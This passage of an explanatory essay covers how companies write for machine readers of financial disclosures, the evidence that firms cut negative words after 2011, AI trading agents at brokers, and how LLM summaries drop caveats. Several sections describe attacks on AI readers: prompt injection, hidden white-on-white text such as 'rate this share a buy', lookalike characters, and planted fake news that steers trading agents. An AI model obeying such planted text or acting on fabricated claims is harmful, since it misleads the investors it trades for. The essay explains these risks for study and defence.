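# Writing for machine readers and the manipulation of text that AI systems act on

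## How software reads text and acts on it

A machine reader is software that turns text into a score, a summary or a decision. In finance, the texts are company reports, press releases, news stories and social media posts, and the readers range from programs that count negative words to AI systems that buy and sell shares. Machines already made 78 percent of all downloads of US companies' annual and quarterly reports in 2016, according to NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a summary of work by four finance scholars. Software now does more with a text before a person sees it, and sometimes no person sees it at all.

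People who write for investors know that software reads their text, and they adapt to it. Some adaptations, such as cleaner tables, help everyone. Others exploit differences between what software and people take from a page, and a few are lies meant to mislead any person or program that accepts them. How well any of these works depends on the steps that lead from reading a text to making a trade.

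### From announcement to trade

In an invented example, a US-listed maker of industrial pumps has lost its largest customer, and its quarterly profit has fallen by a third. The company sends a press release to a newswire, a paid service that distributes announcements to newsrooms and trading desks, and files a copy on EDGAR, the public database of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its executives hold an earnings call, a conference call in which they present the results and take analysts' questions. The company then files a full quarterly report, Form 10-Q, and, after the end of the year, the longer Form 10-K, with audited accounts.

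Both forms contain a Management's Discussion and Analysis (MD&A) section, where managers explain the results in their own words. All of this is disclosure, meaning information a company publishes for investors, whether or not the law requires it. Journalists also write about the lost customer, and strangers post about it on X and Reddit, where nobody has to check a claim before posting it.

Software watches these channels and fetches each new document. A filing arrives as a web page, and a program strips out the formatting code, drops the images, flattens the tables and attaches the company's ticker, the short symbol under which its shares trade. Simple programs also discard colour, font size and position, so a sentence in white letters on a white background, which a person can't see, ends up looking like every other sentence. A badly built table can come out as a run of numbers without columns.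 The SEC requires companies to tag the figures in their financial statements, so software can look up "revenue" by its tag, but the prose of the MD&A has no such tags.

A model then scores or summarises the plain text. For the pump maker, the output might be a score well below zero, or a two-line summary saying that profit fell and a major customer left. A portfolio manager reads the output and decides whether to sell.

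A trading agent, an AI system that reads market data and text and decides whether to buy, sell or hold, does the last two steps together. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, write such an agent as a function π that produces an order on each trading day d:

π(m_d, x_d) = (α_d, q_d, tp_d, sl_d)

Here m_d is a snapshot of the market (prices, trading volume and indicators calculated from them) and x_d is text from news, social media, company fundamentals and sometimes analysts' comments. On the right, α_d is the action (buy, sell or hold) and q_d is the number of shares. The last two terms are the prices at which the agent will later close the position, to take a profit or to cap a loss. No term stands for whether x_d is true. The agent built to test this design is only 130 lines of code around a single call to GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model.

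More elaborate agents also keep a memory, so a text can influence trades long after it arrives. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, illustrate this with a fictional trade in Nvidia shares. On day 1 an altered headline announcing an analyst's upgrade enters the agent's news feed, and the agent saves a favourable view of the company in its memory. Acting on that view, it buys 2,000 shares on day 3 and another 1,000 on day 5. By day 9 the position has lost money, and the firm opens a review. Order records show what the agent bought, but to learn why, the reviewers would need a record of what went into its memory on day 1. Ren and colleagues found no study of trading agents that records everything needed to reconstruct a single decision.

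### Word lists, sentiment models and LLMs

The oldest machine readers in common use count words. A researcher lists positive and negative words, and a program uses the lists to compute a sentiment score, which measures how positive or negative a text is. One simple version is (P − N) / T, where P and N are the counts of positive and negative words and T is the total number of words. A 200-word passage with two positive words and eight negative ones scores −0.03.

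The choice of word list strongly affects the result. General dictionaries of emotional language count "liability" as negative, but the word is ordinary in a balance sheet, so researchers built lists specifically for finance. Even a good list ignores context and counts "we recorded no loss" against the company. Because the lists are public, anyone drafting a report can run the same count on the draft and change the negative words.

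Trained sentiment models use context. The best-known family descends from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT learned patterns of usage by guessing missing words in a large body of text. Developers then train it further on sentences that people have marked as positive, negative or neutral. FinBERT is a version for financial text. A model trained this way can learn that "the loss narrowed" is good news. It has no word list that writers can consult, but those with a copy of the model can test drafts against it. The original BERT takes only about 500 words or word fragments at a time, so software has to split a long 10-K into passages and combine their scores.

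A large language model (LLM) is an AI model that is trained on large amounts of text and can read, write and follow instructions. It can summarise a 10-K, compare it with last year's, search the web for the name of a customer the filing doesn't identify and, if its operator connects it to a brokerage account, place an order. Some trading systems use one model with a memory. Ren and colleagues describe others that copy the structure of a trading firm, with separate analyst, researcher, trader and risk roles that debate before they act.

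This flexibility makes LLMs vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a writer places an instruction in a document in the hope that the model will follow it instead of its operator's instructions. This is possible because an LLM receives the operator's instructions and the document as one stream of text, with no firm barrier between them. A word counter is not vulnerable because it would only count the words in the instruction.

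LLM agents are also harder to predict than word lists, which give the same text the same score every time. Ren and colleagues report that agents' decisions are not reliably repeatable on identical inputs, and that the vendor of a hosted model can change it while the agent is in use. A writer who tunes a report to one model, or a firm that tests its agent, has no guarantee that the results will hold the next month.

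### How common machine reading is

The most detailed recent figures come from the Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), which represents US public company auditors. In May 2026 it surveyed 100 institutional investors (professionals who invest on behalf of others) with at least $500 million under management. In *How Investors are Using AI in the Decision-Making Process* (2026), 68 percent say they use AI extensively or moderately in investment research, and 83 percent expect their use to grow within two years.

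*How Investors Are Using AI to Review Your Disclosures* (Dunshee, 2026) reports that 60 percent of investors always or often use AI on earnings call transcripts, compared with 41 percent for 10-Ks and 10-Qs. Another 33 percent occasionally use it on those filings. The most common tasks are extracting particular figures (60 percent) and summarising sections such as the MD&A (58 percent). Close to half also use AI to look for inconsistencies between a company's narrative and its numbers.

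Sixty percent of these investors said AI informs their decisions with human oversight, and only 10 percent gave it a primary and directing role, according to *How Institutional Investors Are Using AI for Investment Decisions*, the law firm Cooley's digest of the same survey.

With a sample of 100, even a perfectly random one, a figure near 50 percent could be off by about ten points either way. The CAQ also has an interest in the subject, since it argues that AI makes auditors more important. But other surveys point the same way. PwC's *When AI becomes the reader* (2026) cites the firm's own 2025 survey, in which 62 percent of investors used AI to analyse filings and call transcripts. The communications firm Brunswick Group asked about a change of habit, which is more telling than adoption rates. Axios' *How institutional investors are using AI in investment research* (2026) reports that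 46 percent of Brunswick's respondents say they are more likely to skip earnings calls and review AI summaries instead, so the summary may be the only version those investors see.

Individual investors' AI tools went from reading to trading within a few months in 2026. In May, Robinhood (2026), a US broker popular with small investors, let customers connect their own AI agents to a separate account. The agents connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI applications use outside tools. Robinhood warns in its terms that an agent may place orders without the customer's direct input on each one, and that the company does not supervise or audit the agents.

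Interactive Brokers (2026), a larger international broker, was more cautious at first. In June its clients could draft trades in Anthropic's Claude but had to approve every one. In July it extended the connection to nearly any tool that supports MCP. By October eligible clients could authorise a connected AI to watch more than 75,000 listed securities and trade on criteria the clients set. *Interactive Brokers rolls outs natural language AI trading interface* (Bulusu, 2026) reports that these orders don't need approval trade by trade. In Europe, Scalable Capital in August became the first bank to let customers trade with real money through ChatGPT, Claude or Grok, according to PYMNTS's *Retail Investing Opens Up to AI Assistants* (2026).

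In late September Robinhood announced agents inside its own app. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, describes them as available to millions of users, with a choice of OpenAI and Anthropic models. These models are much stronger than the small one in Wang and Saxena's test agent. By then, Robinhood (2026) reported, over 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents, and agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. That is about 200 uses per account a day, though a use may be a price check rather than an order. By default, the new agents ask the customer to approve each trade, but the customer can switch this off. Customers can also subscribe their agents to extra data, including an $8-a-month service that tracks emerging stories about shares in social media chatter, so unverified posts can reach a trading agent.

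Customers held more than $250 million in Robinhood's agent accounts by the company's October earnings call, as translated in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). Total assets on the platform were close to $400 billion, so agents still had access to less than a tenth of one percent of them.

Cohen (2026), in *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*, reports that the broker Charles Schwab and the bank JPMorgan Chase block outside AI agents that try to log in as customers. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, counted only 30 to 50 attempts a week by a given agent and saw little interest among clients. But Schwab does let LLMs connect through a channel it controls, where they can't move money, and a growing number of its clients trade that way. The dispute is mostly over who controls the connection. Schwab's controls restrict which software can enter an account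 but don't check the news that the software has read.

### Five things a writer can do to a machine reader

The techniques differ in how far they depend on the reader being a machine.

| What the writer does | Example | Whom it can deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Makes text easier to parse | Tags a table so that software can tell its columns apart | Nobody |
| Manages its tone | Swaps "loss" for a milder word that the negative list lacks | Mainly machines, sometimes people |
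| Places or omits facts so that readers miss them | Moves the lost customer to the middle of a long report | Both |
| Adds hidden text | Writes "rate this share a buy" in white on white | Machines only |
| Publishes false claims | Posts that police have arrested the chief executive | Both |

Tone management is hard to call a lie because it doesn't change the reported facts. A careful person who reads the milder word still sees the same fall in profit, while a word counter records only that there is one fewer negative word. An LLM can read the profit figure too, but it may repeat the cheerful wording in its summary.

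Where information appears in a document affects how likely tired people and some software are to miss it. Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* describes a class on AI and financial information in which the teacher, Levy, has students shuffle the paragraphs of a company's disclosure without rewriting them. Some AI models were less likely to pick up content in the middle of a document, and other students then try to undo this bias. A company can also leave information out, but software that compares this year's filing with last year's may detect the omission sooner than a person would.

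Hidden text is text that software reads but a person looking at the page does not see. It only partly overlaps with prompt injection, though people often equate the two, because hidden text may contain a false claim without any instruction, and an injected instruction may be visible. Another variant replaces letters with lookalikes. A Cyrillic "а" looks the same on screen as a Latin "a" but has a different character code, so a model may fail to recognise a company's name that a person would read easily.

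False claims can manipulate an AI system without any trick of this kind. Wang and Saxena use the term information injection for placing false or slanted claims in the sources an AI system relies on, and they assume an attacker with only a social media account. In their experiments, fabricated news changed trading agents' decisions far more often than injected instructions did. Their explanation is that a command to ignore its instructions conflicts with the goal an agent's operator gave it, while a report of a chief executive's arrest is the kind of information the operator told it to act on.

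## How companies changed their filings for sentiment software

A favourable sentiment score is worth money to a company when investors trade on it. If the company knows how the software computes the score, it can improve the score by changing its wording without changing its business. Computer scientists use the term strategic classification for cases where people who know a scoring rule alter the information they feed into it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes this as a game between two players. The Jury designs a rule for sorting people, and the Contestant, who knows the rule, may change what the Jury will see, which takes money or effort. The Jury tries to judge the Contestant as he was before the changes.

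Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Counts of negative words may track how share prices react to annual reports, but the relationship may weaken once the people who write the reports start avoiding those words.

*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) starts from the observation that people still try to manipulate a rule they can't see. For example, a borrower can guess that closing a credit card might help without knowing the bank's formula. In finance, the most popular sentiment word list is public anyway.

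### How tone management can reorder companies

Suppose a program estimates a company's quality as q + m, where q is the true quality and m is the amount by which careful wording lifts the estimate. The company gains b for each unit of m, through a higher share price. It pays km²/2, a cost that grows faster than the tone itself because each further softening is harder to defend to auditors and courts. Its net gain is

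bm − km²/2

which is largest when the benefit of a little more tone, b, equals the extra cost, km. The company therefore chooses m = b/k. With b = 1, two companies with different costs come out in the wrong order:

| | True quality q | Cost k | Tone m = b/k | Score q + m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 1.0 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Company B | 1.2 | 4 | 0.25 | 1.45 |

An investor who suspects this might subtract the average tone, 0.375, from both scores. That leaves A at 1.125 and B at 1.075, still in the wrong order, because subtracting the same number from every score can't change a ranking. If both companies had k = 2, each would add 0.50, and subtracting the average would recover their true qualities exactly. So the harm comes from the difference in costs, which the investor can't observe.

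Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, prove a general version of this result with the same kind of cost. Their remedy is to give the manipulable data less weight. If investors in the example halve the weight they put on text, b falls to 0.5, A adds 0.25 and B adds 0.125. A then scores 1.25 and B scores 1.325, so B, the better company, ranks first.

It is harder to decide how far to cut the weight. In Frankel and Kartik's numerical illustration, true quality and the ability to game vary equally across companies and are unrelated. A naive reader, which gives the data a weight of 1, makes errors as large as if it had ignored the data, even after subtracting the average inflation. A reader that keeps re-estimating the weight as companies adapt will settle at about 0.68, but the most accurate weight is about 0.59.

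A weight of 0.59 is hard to stick to. Companies inflate less at that weight, so their data become more reliable, and the reader would then do better in the short run by raising the weight to 0.74. Frankel and Kartik point out that a bank which deliberately underuses credit data will lose out to its competitors. Hedge funds are in the same position, so a market full of them is unlikely to adopt the lower weight voluntarily. The loss from staying at the higher weight is small in this example. Frankel and Kartik's formula gives a mean squared error of about 0.32, compared with about 0.29 at the lower weight.

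### A model of the company and the trading machine

The main evidence that companies respond to this incentive comes from *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), by the four finance scholars who produced the 78 percent figure for machine downloads. The paper appeared in the *Review of Financial Studies*, and its June 2022 draft sets out the model and tables at length.

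In the model, a company publishes a report and a trader reads it by machine. The trader's signal is the company's true value plus tone plus noise, where noise is what gets lost when software parses a badly formatted file. The better the signal, the more the trader buys. A market maker, the dealer who sets the price, sees only the total of all orders, including some from people trading for unrelated reasons, so it can't work out the trader's signal exactly. The company wants a high share price, but adding tone can damage its reputation and lead to lawsuits, and producing cleaner files requires spending on technology.

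With the symbols simplified, Cao and colleagues find that the company's best choice of tone is

a = wV / (4c(V + N))

where w is how much the company cares about its share price, c is the cost of tone, V is the variance of the company's true value and N is the variance of the parsing noise. As N falls, a rises. If a company starts with as much noise as there is uncertainty about its value (N = V) and removes all of it, the tone it chooses doubles. The price also responds twice as strongly to each unit of tone, so the total effect on the price is four times as large.

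In the simplest version of the model, the only benefit of making a file easier to parse is that its tone counts for more, so a company that didn't manage its tone would gain nothing from doing it. Clean formatting can therefore be a sign that a company is managing its tone, although real companies have other reasons to format a table properly, including the SEC's rules.

The model assumes that the trader and the market maker fail to correct fully for tone. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a machine reader could learn to do so over time. But if companies differ in their costs, as A and B do above, even a reader that fully understands how companies adjust their tone can't correct each score. In an extended version with many traders, companies adjust their tone more and produce cleaner files as the number of machine traders grows.

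### Measuring who reads a filing

To test this, Cao and colleagues needed to know which companies had many machine readers. The SEC's logs for EDGAR record the internet address and time of every download from 2003 to June 2017. They treated an address as a machine if it downloaded the filings of more than 50 different companies in one day, and added the web crawlers identified in the logs. They then counted machine downloads in the first seven days after each 10-K or 10-Q appeared. The yearly total rose from about 361,000 in 2003 to 165 million in 2016.

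A company can't know who will download a report before filing it, so the measure uses the average number of machine downloads of the company's filings over the previous four quarters, on a logarithmic scale. All other downloads form a separate measure, a rough count of human readers.

Two further measures don't depend on the logs. AI ownership is the percentage of a company's shares owned by investment firms that have advertised AI jobs in the past five years. AI talent supply is the share of working-age people with information technology degrees in the states where a company's investors have their headquarters, weighted by the size of each holding. This measure is deliberately the most indirect. Investors might buy AI tools because certain companies' reports suit them, but most chose their headquarters before such tools existed. Investors in states with many such graduates may still prefer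 particular kinds of company, so the measure doesn't entirely avoid the same problem.

The researchers also traced the busiest addresses to their owners. Among institutional investors, Renaissance Technologies had the most downloads between 2004 and 2016, with 537,000, followed by Two Sigma with 515,000. Both are hedge funds that trade by computer, as are three others in the top ten, so algorithmic investors do collect filings in bulk. But the top 20 institutions together made only about 2.5 million downloads over the whole period, equivalent to less than 2 percent of the machine downloads in 2016 alone. Funds can also buy filings from data vendors or download them through addresses that nobody can trace to them, but most of the traffic behind the measure still has no identified investor.

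### Cleaner files and faster trades

Cao and colleagues measure machine readability, the ease with which a program can process a filing, as the average of five scores:

- how easily software can separate tables from text
- how easily it can extract numbers from text
- whether tables have headings and clear row, column and cell separators
- whether the filing contains everything it needs, without relying on external exhibits
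- what share of its characters belong to the standard ASCII set, the basic letters, digits and punctuation of English computing

The difference can be invisible to a person. The restaurant chain Applebee's filed a 10-K in 2005 that scored almost two standard deviations below the mean (a standard deviation is the typical spread around an average), and Bank of Hawaii filed one in February 2012 that scored more than two above. The tables in the two filings look much alike in a web browser, but the code behind the bank's is far easier for a program to parse.

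Companies with more machine downloads filed more readable documents. A rise of one standard deviation in expected machine downloads was associated with a rise of 0.24 standard deviations in readability. This estimate compares each company with itself over time and controls for changes common to all companies in a given year and for size, profitability, debt and other traits. Other versions of the test gave estimates as low as 0.18. Downloads by people had no clear relationship with readability, as one would expect if companies were formatting for software. Readability was less strongly linked to AI talent supply (0.12) and AI ownership (0.04).

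The 0.24 figure is for a difference of one standard deviation in machine downloads, which means almost six times as many downloads. Much of that spread comes from growth in traffic between 2004 and 2016. In a separate table, the year, the company's identity and its other traits together explain 94 percent of the variation in downloads, leaving a spread about a quarter as wide as the original. For differences of the size the test actually compares, the association is reliable but small, closer to 0.06 standard deviations than 0.24.

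Nearly three-quarters of it also comes from two of the five components, self-contained filings and standard characters. The scores for tables and numbers, which matter most to anyone extracting financial results, changed much less. Cao and colleagues also looked for sudden upgrades, since a company is more likely to replace its filing software once than to adjust its formatting every quarter. Companies whose machine downloads had recently grown were slightly more likely to make such an upgrade.

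Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, distinguish gaming a score from improving the quality the score is supposed to measure. A cleaner table lets software measure a company more accurately without making the company better or leaving any reader worse informed, so strictly speaking it is neither gaming nor improvement.

Some other investors may still be worse off. Cao and colleagues used trading records to measure how soon after a filing appeared on EDGAR the company's shares were first traded. They also measured the time to the first trade that would have been profitable, before costs, at the price 15 minutes later. When machine downloads were one standard deviation higher, that profitable trade came 13 to 22 seconds sooner, and the effect was somewhat stronger for more readable filings. The first trade of any kind came 9 to 15 seconds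 sooner, though this result is weak in the stricter versions of the test.

The gap between shares' bid and offer prices also widened by an extra 14 basis points (0.14 percentage points) after these filings, or about a fifth of the median gap. Market makers widen this gap when they fear that the other side knows more than they do. For about 15 minutes, people without the software may therefore pay a little more to trade.

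### The word list of 2011

The formatting changes in the study are harmless, but the researchers also tested whether companies managed their tone for software. They needed a time when the software changed and the human readers didn't, and they found one in the history of sentiment word lists.

For years, researchers who wanted to count negative words used the Harvard General Inquirer, a psychological dictionary of everyday English. Loughran and McDonald (2011), in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, showed that almost three-fourths of the words it counted as negative in 10-Ks from 1994 to 2008 usually aren't negative in a financial report. They published their own list, which became the standard for sentiment software in universities and on trading desks. By 2021 it had about 2,300 negative words, from the obvious ("default") to the surprising ("prone"), according to Quartz's *A 2011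 finance dictionary is reshaping the words companies use*.

Cao and colleagues counted the negative words in every filing and found an average of 1.63 from the Loughran-McDonald list and 4.04 from the Harvard list per 100 words. They then compared filings from 2004 to 2010 with filings from 2012 to 2016, leaving out 2011, the year the Loughran-McDonald list came out. If companies write for software, those with many machine readers should have started to avoid the Loughran-McDonald words after that. Their use of Harvard words should not have fallen in the same way, because the Harvard list was not new.

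That is what happened. The coefficients below come from the version of the test that compares each company with itself. Each is the change in negative words per 100 words when machine downloads increase 2.7-fold (one unit on the natural log scale).

| Negative words counted | Link with machine downloads before 2011 | Change in the link after 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Loughran-McDonald list | −0.019 | −0.050 |
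| Harvard list | −0.008 (not significant) | +0.029 |
| Loughran-McDonald minus Harvard | −0.011 | −0.079 |

All three changes after 2011 are statistically significant at the 1 percent level, so chance alone would rarely produce them. The positive Harvard coefficient suggests that some writers replaced words on the Loughran-McDonald list with synonyms from the older Harvard list. When the researchers instead compared companies within an industry, the Loughran-McDonald coefficient was −0.062 and the Harvard coefficient was close to zero, so the evidence that writers substituted Harvard words is weaker than the evidence that they avoided Loughran-McDonald words.

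In a 40,000-word report, the average company would use about 650 words from the Loughran-McDonald list. According to the table, a company with almost six times the usual machine downloads would cut about 35 of them after 2011. A person would hardly notice the change, but a program that ranks thousands of companies by this count might well move the company up a few places.

The researchers also compared the third of filings with the most machine downloads to the third with the fewest. Until 2011 the two groups followed similar trends. Afterwards all companies used fewer negative words, but the heavily downloaded group cut Loughran-McDonald words faster, relative to Harvard words. The similar trends until 2011 make it less likely that the groups were already diverging before the list came out.

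Among words that only the newer list counts as negative, use of "restatement," "declined," "misstatement," "closure" and "late" fell most in percentage terms, and use of "restructuring" fell most in absolute terms. The ten words with the largest percentage declines became 10 to 35 percent less frequent. Loughran and McDonald had also published lists of words that express legal trouble, uncertainty, weak commitment ("possibly") and strong commitment ("must"). After 2011, companies with many machine readers used words from all four lists less, and reduced the legal words most.

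### Who has the most to gain, and the most to fear

If a more positive tone had no downside, every company would make its filings as positive as possible, and the sentiment score would soon be meaningless. The model therefore predicts that companies manage tone to different degrees, depending on what each stands to gain and lose.

To test whether companies with more to gain changed their filings more, Cao and colleagues compared companies about to raise unusually large amounts from lenders or shareholders with the rest. For the quarter of companies with the greatest need, the link between machine downloads and readability was 0.107, against 0.076 for the others. These companies also cut Loughran-McDonald words (relative to Harvard words) more sharply after 2011, with a coefficient of −0.102 against −0.075. The difference in readability is statistically significant, but the difference in tone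 has a p-value of 0.071, which misses the conventional 5 percent threshold even though the test was one-sided, which makes the threshold easier to reach.

The study measured the legal risk of changing a filing's wording with a forecast of how likely companies in each industry were to be sued. Companies in the riskiest quarter changed their wording less, with a coefficient of −0.054, compared with −0.090 for the rest.

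This result supports the model and is also evidence that real companies face different costs, which is the only reason the scores put A and B in the wrong order in the worked example. An investor who compares two companies by negative word count is therefore partly comparing how much they fear being sued.

### Newer software and the human voice

To avoid relying on a single event, Cao and colleagues looked at others, starting with the release of BERT in 2018. They ran FinBERT, a version of BERT for financial text, on the MD&A sections of 10-Ks from 2016 to 2019 and measured the share of negative sentences. That share fell more after 2018 at companies with more AI ownership, and at companies whose investors had a larger AI talent supply.

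The BERT test rests on much less evidence than the one for 2011. The researchers excluded 2018, so all the "after BERT" filings are from 2019. The test has about 6,400 observations, and the result for AI ownership is barely significant at the 5 percent level, though the result for talent supply is much stronger. The researchers scored the filings with a version of FinBERT that appeared in 2020, so no company could have tested its 2019 drafts on it. At most, the results suggest that companies were adjusting to sentence-reading software in general.

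Investors have also been interested in software that analyses voices since about 2008. The researchers ran one such program on recordings of 43,462 earnings calls from 2010 to 2016. It rated each call for valence (how positive the voices sounded) and arousal (how excited). An increase of one standard deviation in machine downloads of a company's filings was associated with an increase of 0.28 standard deviations in valence. The association with arousal was weak.

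Speakers may sound cheerful because results are good, so the researchers controlled for how far earnings had exceeded analysts' forecasts. The estimate barely changed. But the test has no before-and-after comparison, and nobody counts how many machines analyse a call, so the researchers had to assume that investors who download filings by machine also analyse calls by machine. The correlation is consistent with companies adapting to software, but this is the weakest of the three tests as evidence of cause.

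### Did machine readers cause the change?

The most basic objection is that many machine downloads may not come from investors. Loughran told Quartz that not everyone who downloads filings in bulk wants to trade on them, and that many are programmers looking for text to train their algorithms. The small share of traffic from identified investors supports him. In reply, Cao and colleagues can point out that companies in which AI-using hedge funds own more shares do get more machine downloads, and that the readability result holds under a different definition of a machine. Most importantly, they no longer rely on downloads alone. Their April 2022 version still measured readership only by downloads, but by June they had added AI ownership, AI talent supply and the BERT test.

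Companies could have learned who was downloading their reports, because the SEC published its logs every quarter with a six-month delay. The results were similar when the researchers used downloads from a year earlier, which companies could have looked up. Investor relations staff also talk to large shareholders and would have some idea which ones use such software.

Companies may instead have used fewer negative words because fewer bad things happened to them. The economy was recovering from a financial crisis in the years after 2011, and a company with nothing to restate doesn't need to use the word "restatement." Cao and colleagues added controls for misstatements that led to SEC enforcement, bankruptcies and forced departures of chief executives, and the estimate stayed at −0.078. The controls did not include ordinary restructurings, though "restructuring" is the word that declined most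 in absolute terms.

The hardest objection to answer is that companies may have changed their wording to please people rather than software. The study uses the Harvard list to represent human readers and the Loughran-McDonald list to represent machines. But Loughran and McDonald built their list to capture what words mean in finance, so it is also the better guide to what a human analyst dislikes. As Loughran told Quartz, the word "liabilities" alarms no reader of corporate reports. A lawyer or communications adviser who found the list in 2011 could have used it to make a report more pleasant for people, and the filings would have changed in much the same way.

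The evidence counts against the explanation that companies were following advice about human readers. Analysts disliked the word "misstatement" as much before 2011 as after, so a sudden change needs some other trigger, and the publication of the word list is a plausible one. The researchers add that finance papers take about three years on average to be published, and that the time varies widely, so the list's publication date was close to random. The change was also larger at companies with more machine readers, a difference that advice about human readers wouldn't obviously cause.

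Still, the companies whose filings machines download most are also larger and more heavily traded, and they can afford better advisers. The 2011 test includes company size and human downloads, but it assumes that their effects on wording were the same before and after 2011. If large companies hired advisers who used the list with human readers in mind, the test would wrongly attribute the change in wording to machine readers. The 2011 cutoff is also slightly imprecise because the list had been online since 2009, although it had only ten citations before 2011, against 243 by 2013.

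Accounts from people who do this work help explain their motives. Luke Ellis, chief executive of the investment manager Man Group, learned that investors' software could collect and analyse his speech instantly. Cao and colleagues, citing the *Financial Times*, report that he took coaching to avoid words and phrases that might hurt Man's share price when algorithms analysed them. He had reason to take the software seriously, as language processing was a major area of research at Man's own computer-driven fund, the fund told Reuters in *AI can see through you*.

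Quartz collected other examples. The editor of *IR Magazine* recalled that a Canadian insurer used IBM's Watson to check the sentiment of its language. Nils Paellmann, formerly of T-Mobile's investor relations team, said his colleagues changed as few words as possible from one quarter to the next because they knew that software compares filings and flags changes. The public relations team also drafted earnings releases so that the first automated headlines would sound positive.

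These accounts show that some companies wrote with software in mind, but not how many did or whether the word list was their main concern. T-Mobile's habit of leaving the text alone would even have kept old negative words in place. The accounts also date from 2020 and 2021, when newspapers had already covered the study. Cao and colleagues say their working paper raised awareness of the practice, so some companies may have learned it from the research.

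Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the study or a direct challenge to it. Its download data end in June 2017 and its BERT test ends in 2019, so it covers no filings written since ChatGPT's release. On balance, the evidence that companies with many machine readers changed their wording after 2011 is strong. They most likely did so because of the machines, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and part of it may be due to advisers who had human readers in mind.

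### What happened to the score

Goodhart's law predicts that a word count will become less useful once companies manage it. Cao and colleagues find that negative word counts predicted share returns less well after 2011, but they are cautious about attributing this to companies changing their wording. Signals that academics publish often weaken because investors trade on them until the profit is gone, which would happen even if companies hadn't changed their filings.

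García, Hu and Rohrer (2022), in *The colour of finance words*, used share price reactions to train an algorithm to identify which words and pairs of words are good or bad news. Their dictionaries predicted price movements better than the Loughran-McDonald list in data that was not used to train the algorithm. The old list may have done worse because companies had started avoiding its negative words, or because a list compiled by judgement was never as good as one learned from prices. The comparison fits both explanations. Companies could also check their drafts against the new dictionaries and change their wording, as they did with the old list.

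## How company disclosure has changed since ChatGPT

A word count gives "restructuring" the same weight on page 90 as on page 2, so a company can lower the count only by changing its words. An LLM that summarises a 40,000-word filing in one page leaves out almost all of it. The writer can therefore try to influence which facts reach the investor and how much weight they get, sometimes without changing the wording.

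A company can test its draft on the commercial models its investors use, but how much it could gain depends on how well current models handle long documents.

### Facts in the middle

Older models such as GPT-3.5 answered questions less accurately when the relevant passage was in the middle of a long input than when it was near either end, an effect researchers call "lost in the middle." The shuffling exercise in Bradford Levy's class at the University of Chicago, where students might move section seven of a 10-K to the front, is based on this effect. Bloomberg Government gives no figures for how much this changed the models' responses.

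A document's position has only a small effect on the accuracy of the strongest models tested recently. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 documents and a question that only one document answered, and tried that document in five positions. In English, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 differed by 2.1 percentage points between the best and worst positions. The gap was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model. Gaps were often wider in other languages, reaching 6.2 points in Arabic for DeepSeek-V4, a very large Chinese model. Position had almost no effect on models that reason at length before they answer.

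The kind of question also matters. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports no middle effect in Anthropic's Claude, even with the model's input almost full, when each question asked for a named drug's result in a named test and so had exactly one right answer. But in *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), which tests AI assistants on people's long personal histories, every system was less accurate about the middle of histories of around 400,000 tokens or more. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes, and a 40,000-word 10-K has a little over 50,000 of them.

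A company would therefore probably gain little by moving a paragraph to the middle of one 10-K if an investor uses a strong model to look up a particular number. It might gain more if an agent loads ten years of filings at once to answer a broad question about risk.

### What summaries leave out

Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev withdrew *Bloated Disclosures* (2023) in October 2025, after one of them tried to replicate its key results and could not. The paper had reported that ChatGPT's summaries of positive company documents were more positive than the originals, and that its summaries of negative ones were more negative. A company could exploit such an effect by making its report slightly more positive and letting the software amplify the tone, but the paper is no longer evidence that the effect exists.

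Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) found something closer to the opposite in summaries of product reviews. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, most of the models they tested changed the framing of about 15 percent of texts, and for Amazon reviews the most common change was from positive to neutral. The models were old and product reviews are very different from an MD&A, so this is also weak evidence about filings.

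There is much better evidence that summaries lose caveats. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) took 300 MD&A sections from the 2025 quarterly reports of S&P 100 companies. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, condensed each into bullet points about 4 percent as long as the original. Another model then read either the original or the summary and made a bearish, neutral or bullish judgement. For 31.5 percent of the MD&As, the summary led to a different judgement from the original. When the second model read the original again, its judgement changed for 7.0 percent. The figures for earnings calls were 24.9 and 5.7 percent.

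A summary could change the judgement without being false. The summaries kept the headline results but dropped many of the caveats, comparisons and offsetting facts, whose share of the content fell from 25 percent in the MD&As to 9 percent in the summaries. Among summaries that had changed the judgement, restoring the missing context brought back the original judgement in 37 percent of cases, compared with 16 to 19 percent for restoring the same number of other facts.

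Writers could exploit this in a way that Lee and colleagues didn't test. A company might report that revenue rose 12 percent and explain two sentences later that most of the rise came from a single order it doesn't expect to be repeated. A summary may keep the 12 percent and omit the order, even though the company disclosed both.

But a company can't easily plan for the result, because it doesn't know which model its investors use and the models differ. Some pushed judgements towards bearish and others towards bullish, and on average two models' summaries of the same document led to different judgements about a quarter of the time. Investors can also partly protect themselves with a simple instruction. Telling the summariser to keep the caveats and comparisons needed to interpret each point reduced the share of changed judgements on MD&As from 31.5 to 21.2 percent.

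### Finding a fact without using it

Software that keeps the whole filing can still give a fact no weight. *Reading Is Not Using* (Liu and Liu, preliminary draft, August 2026) measured separately whether a model could find a piece of bad news and whether that news affected its judgement.

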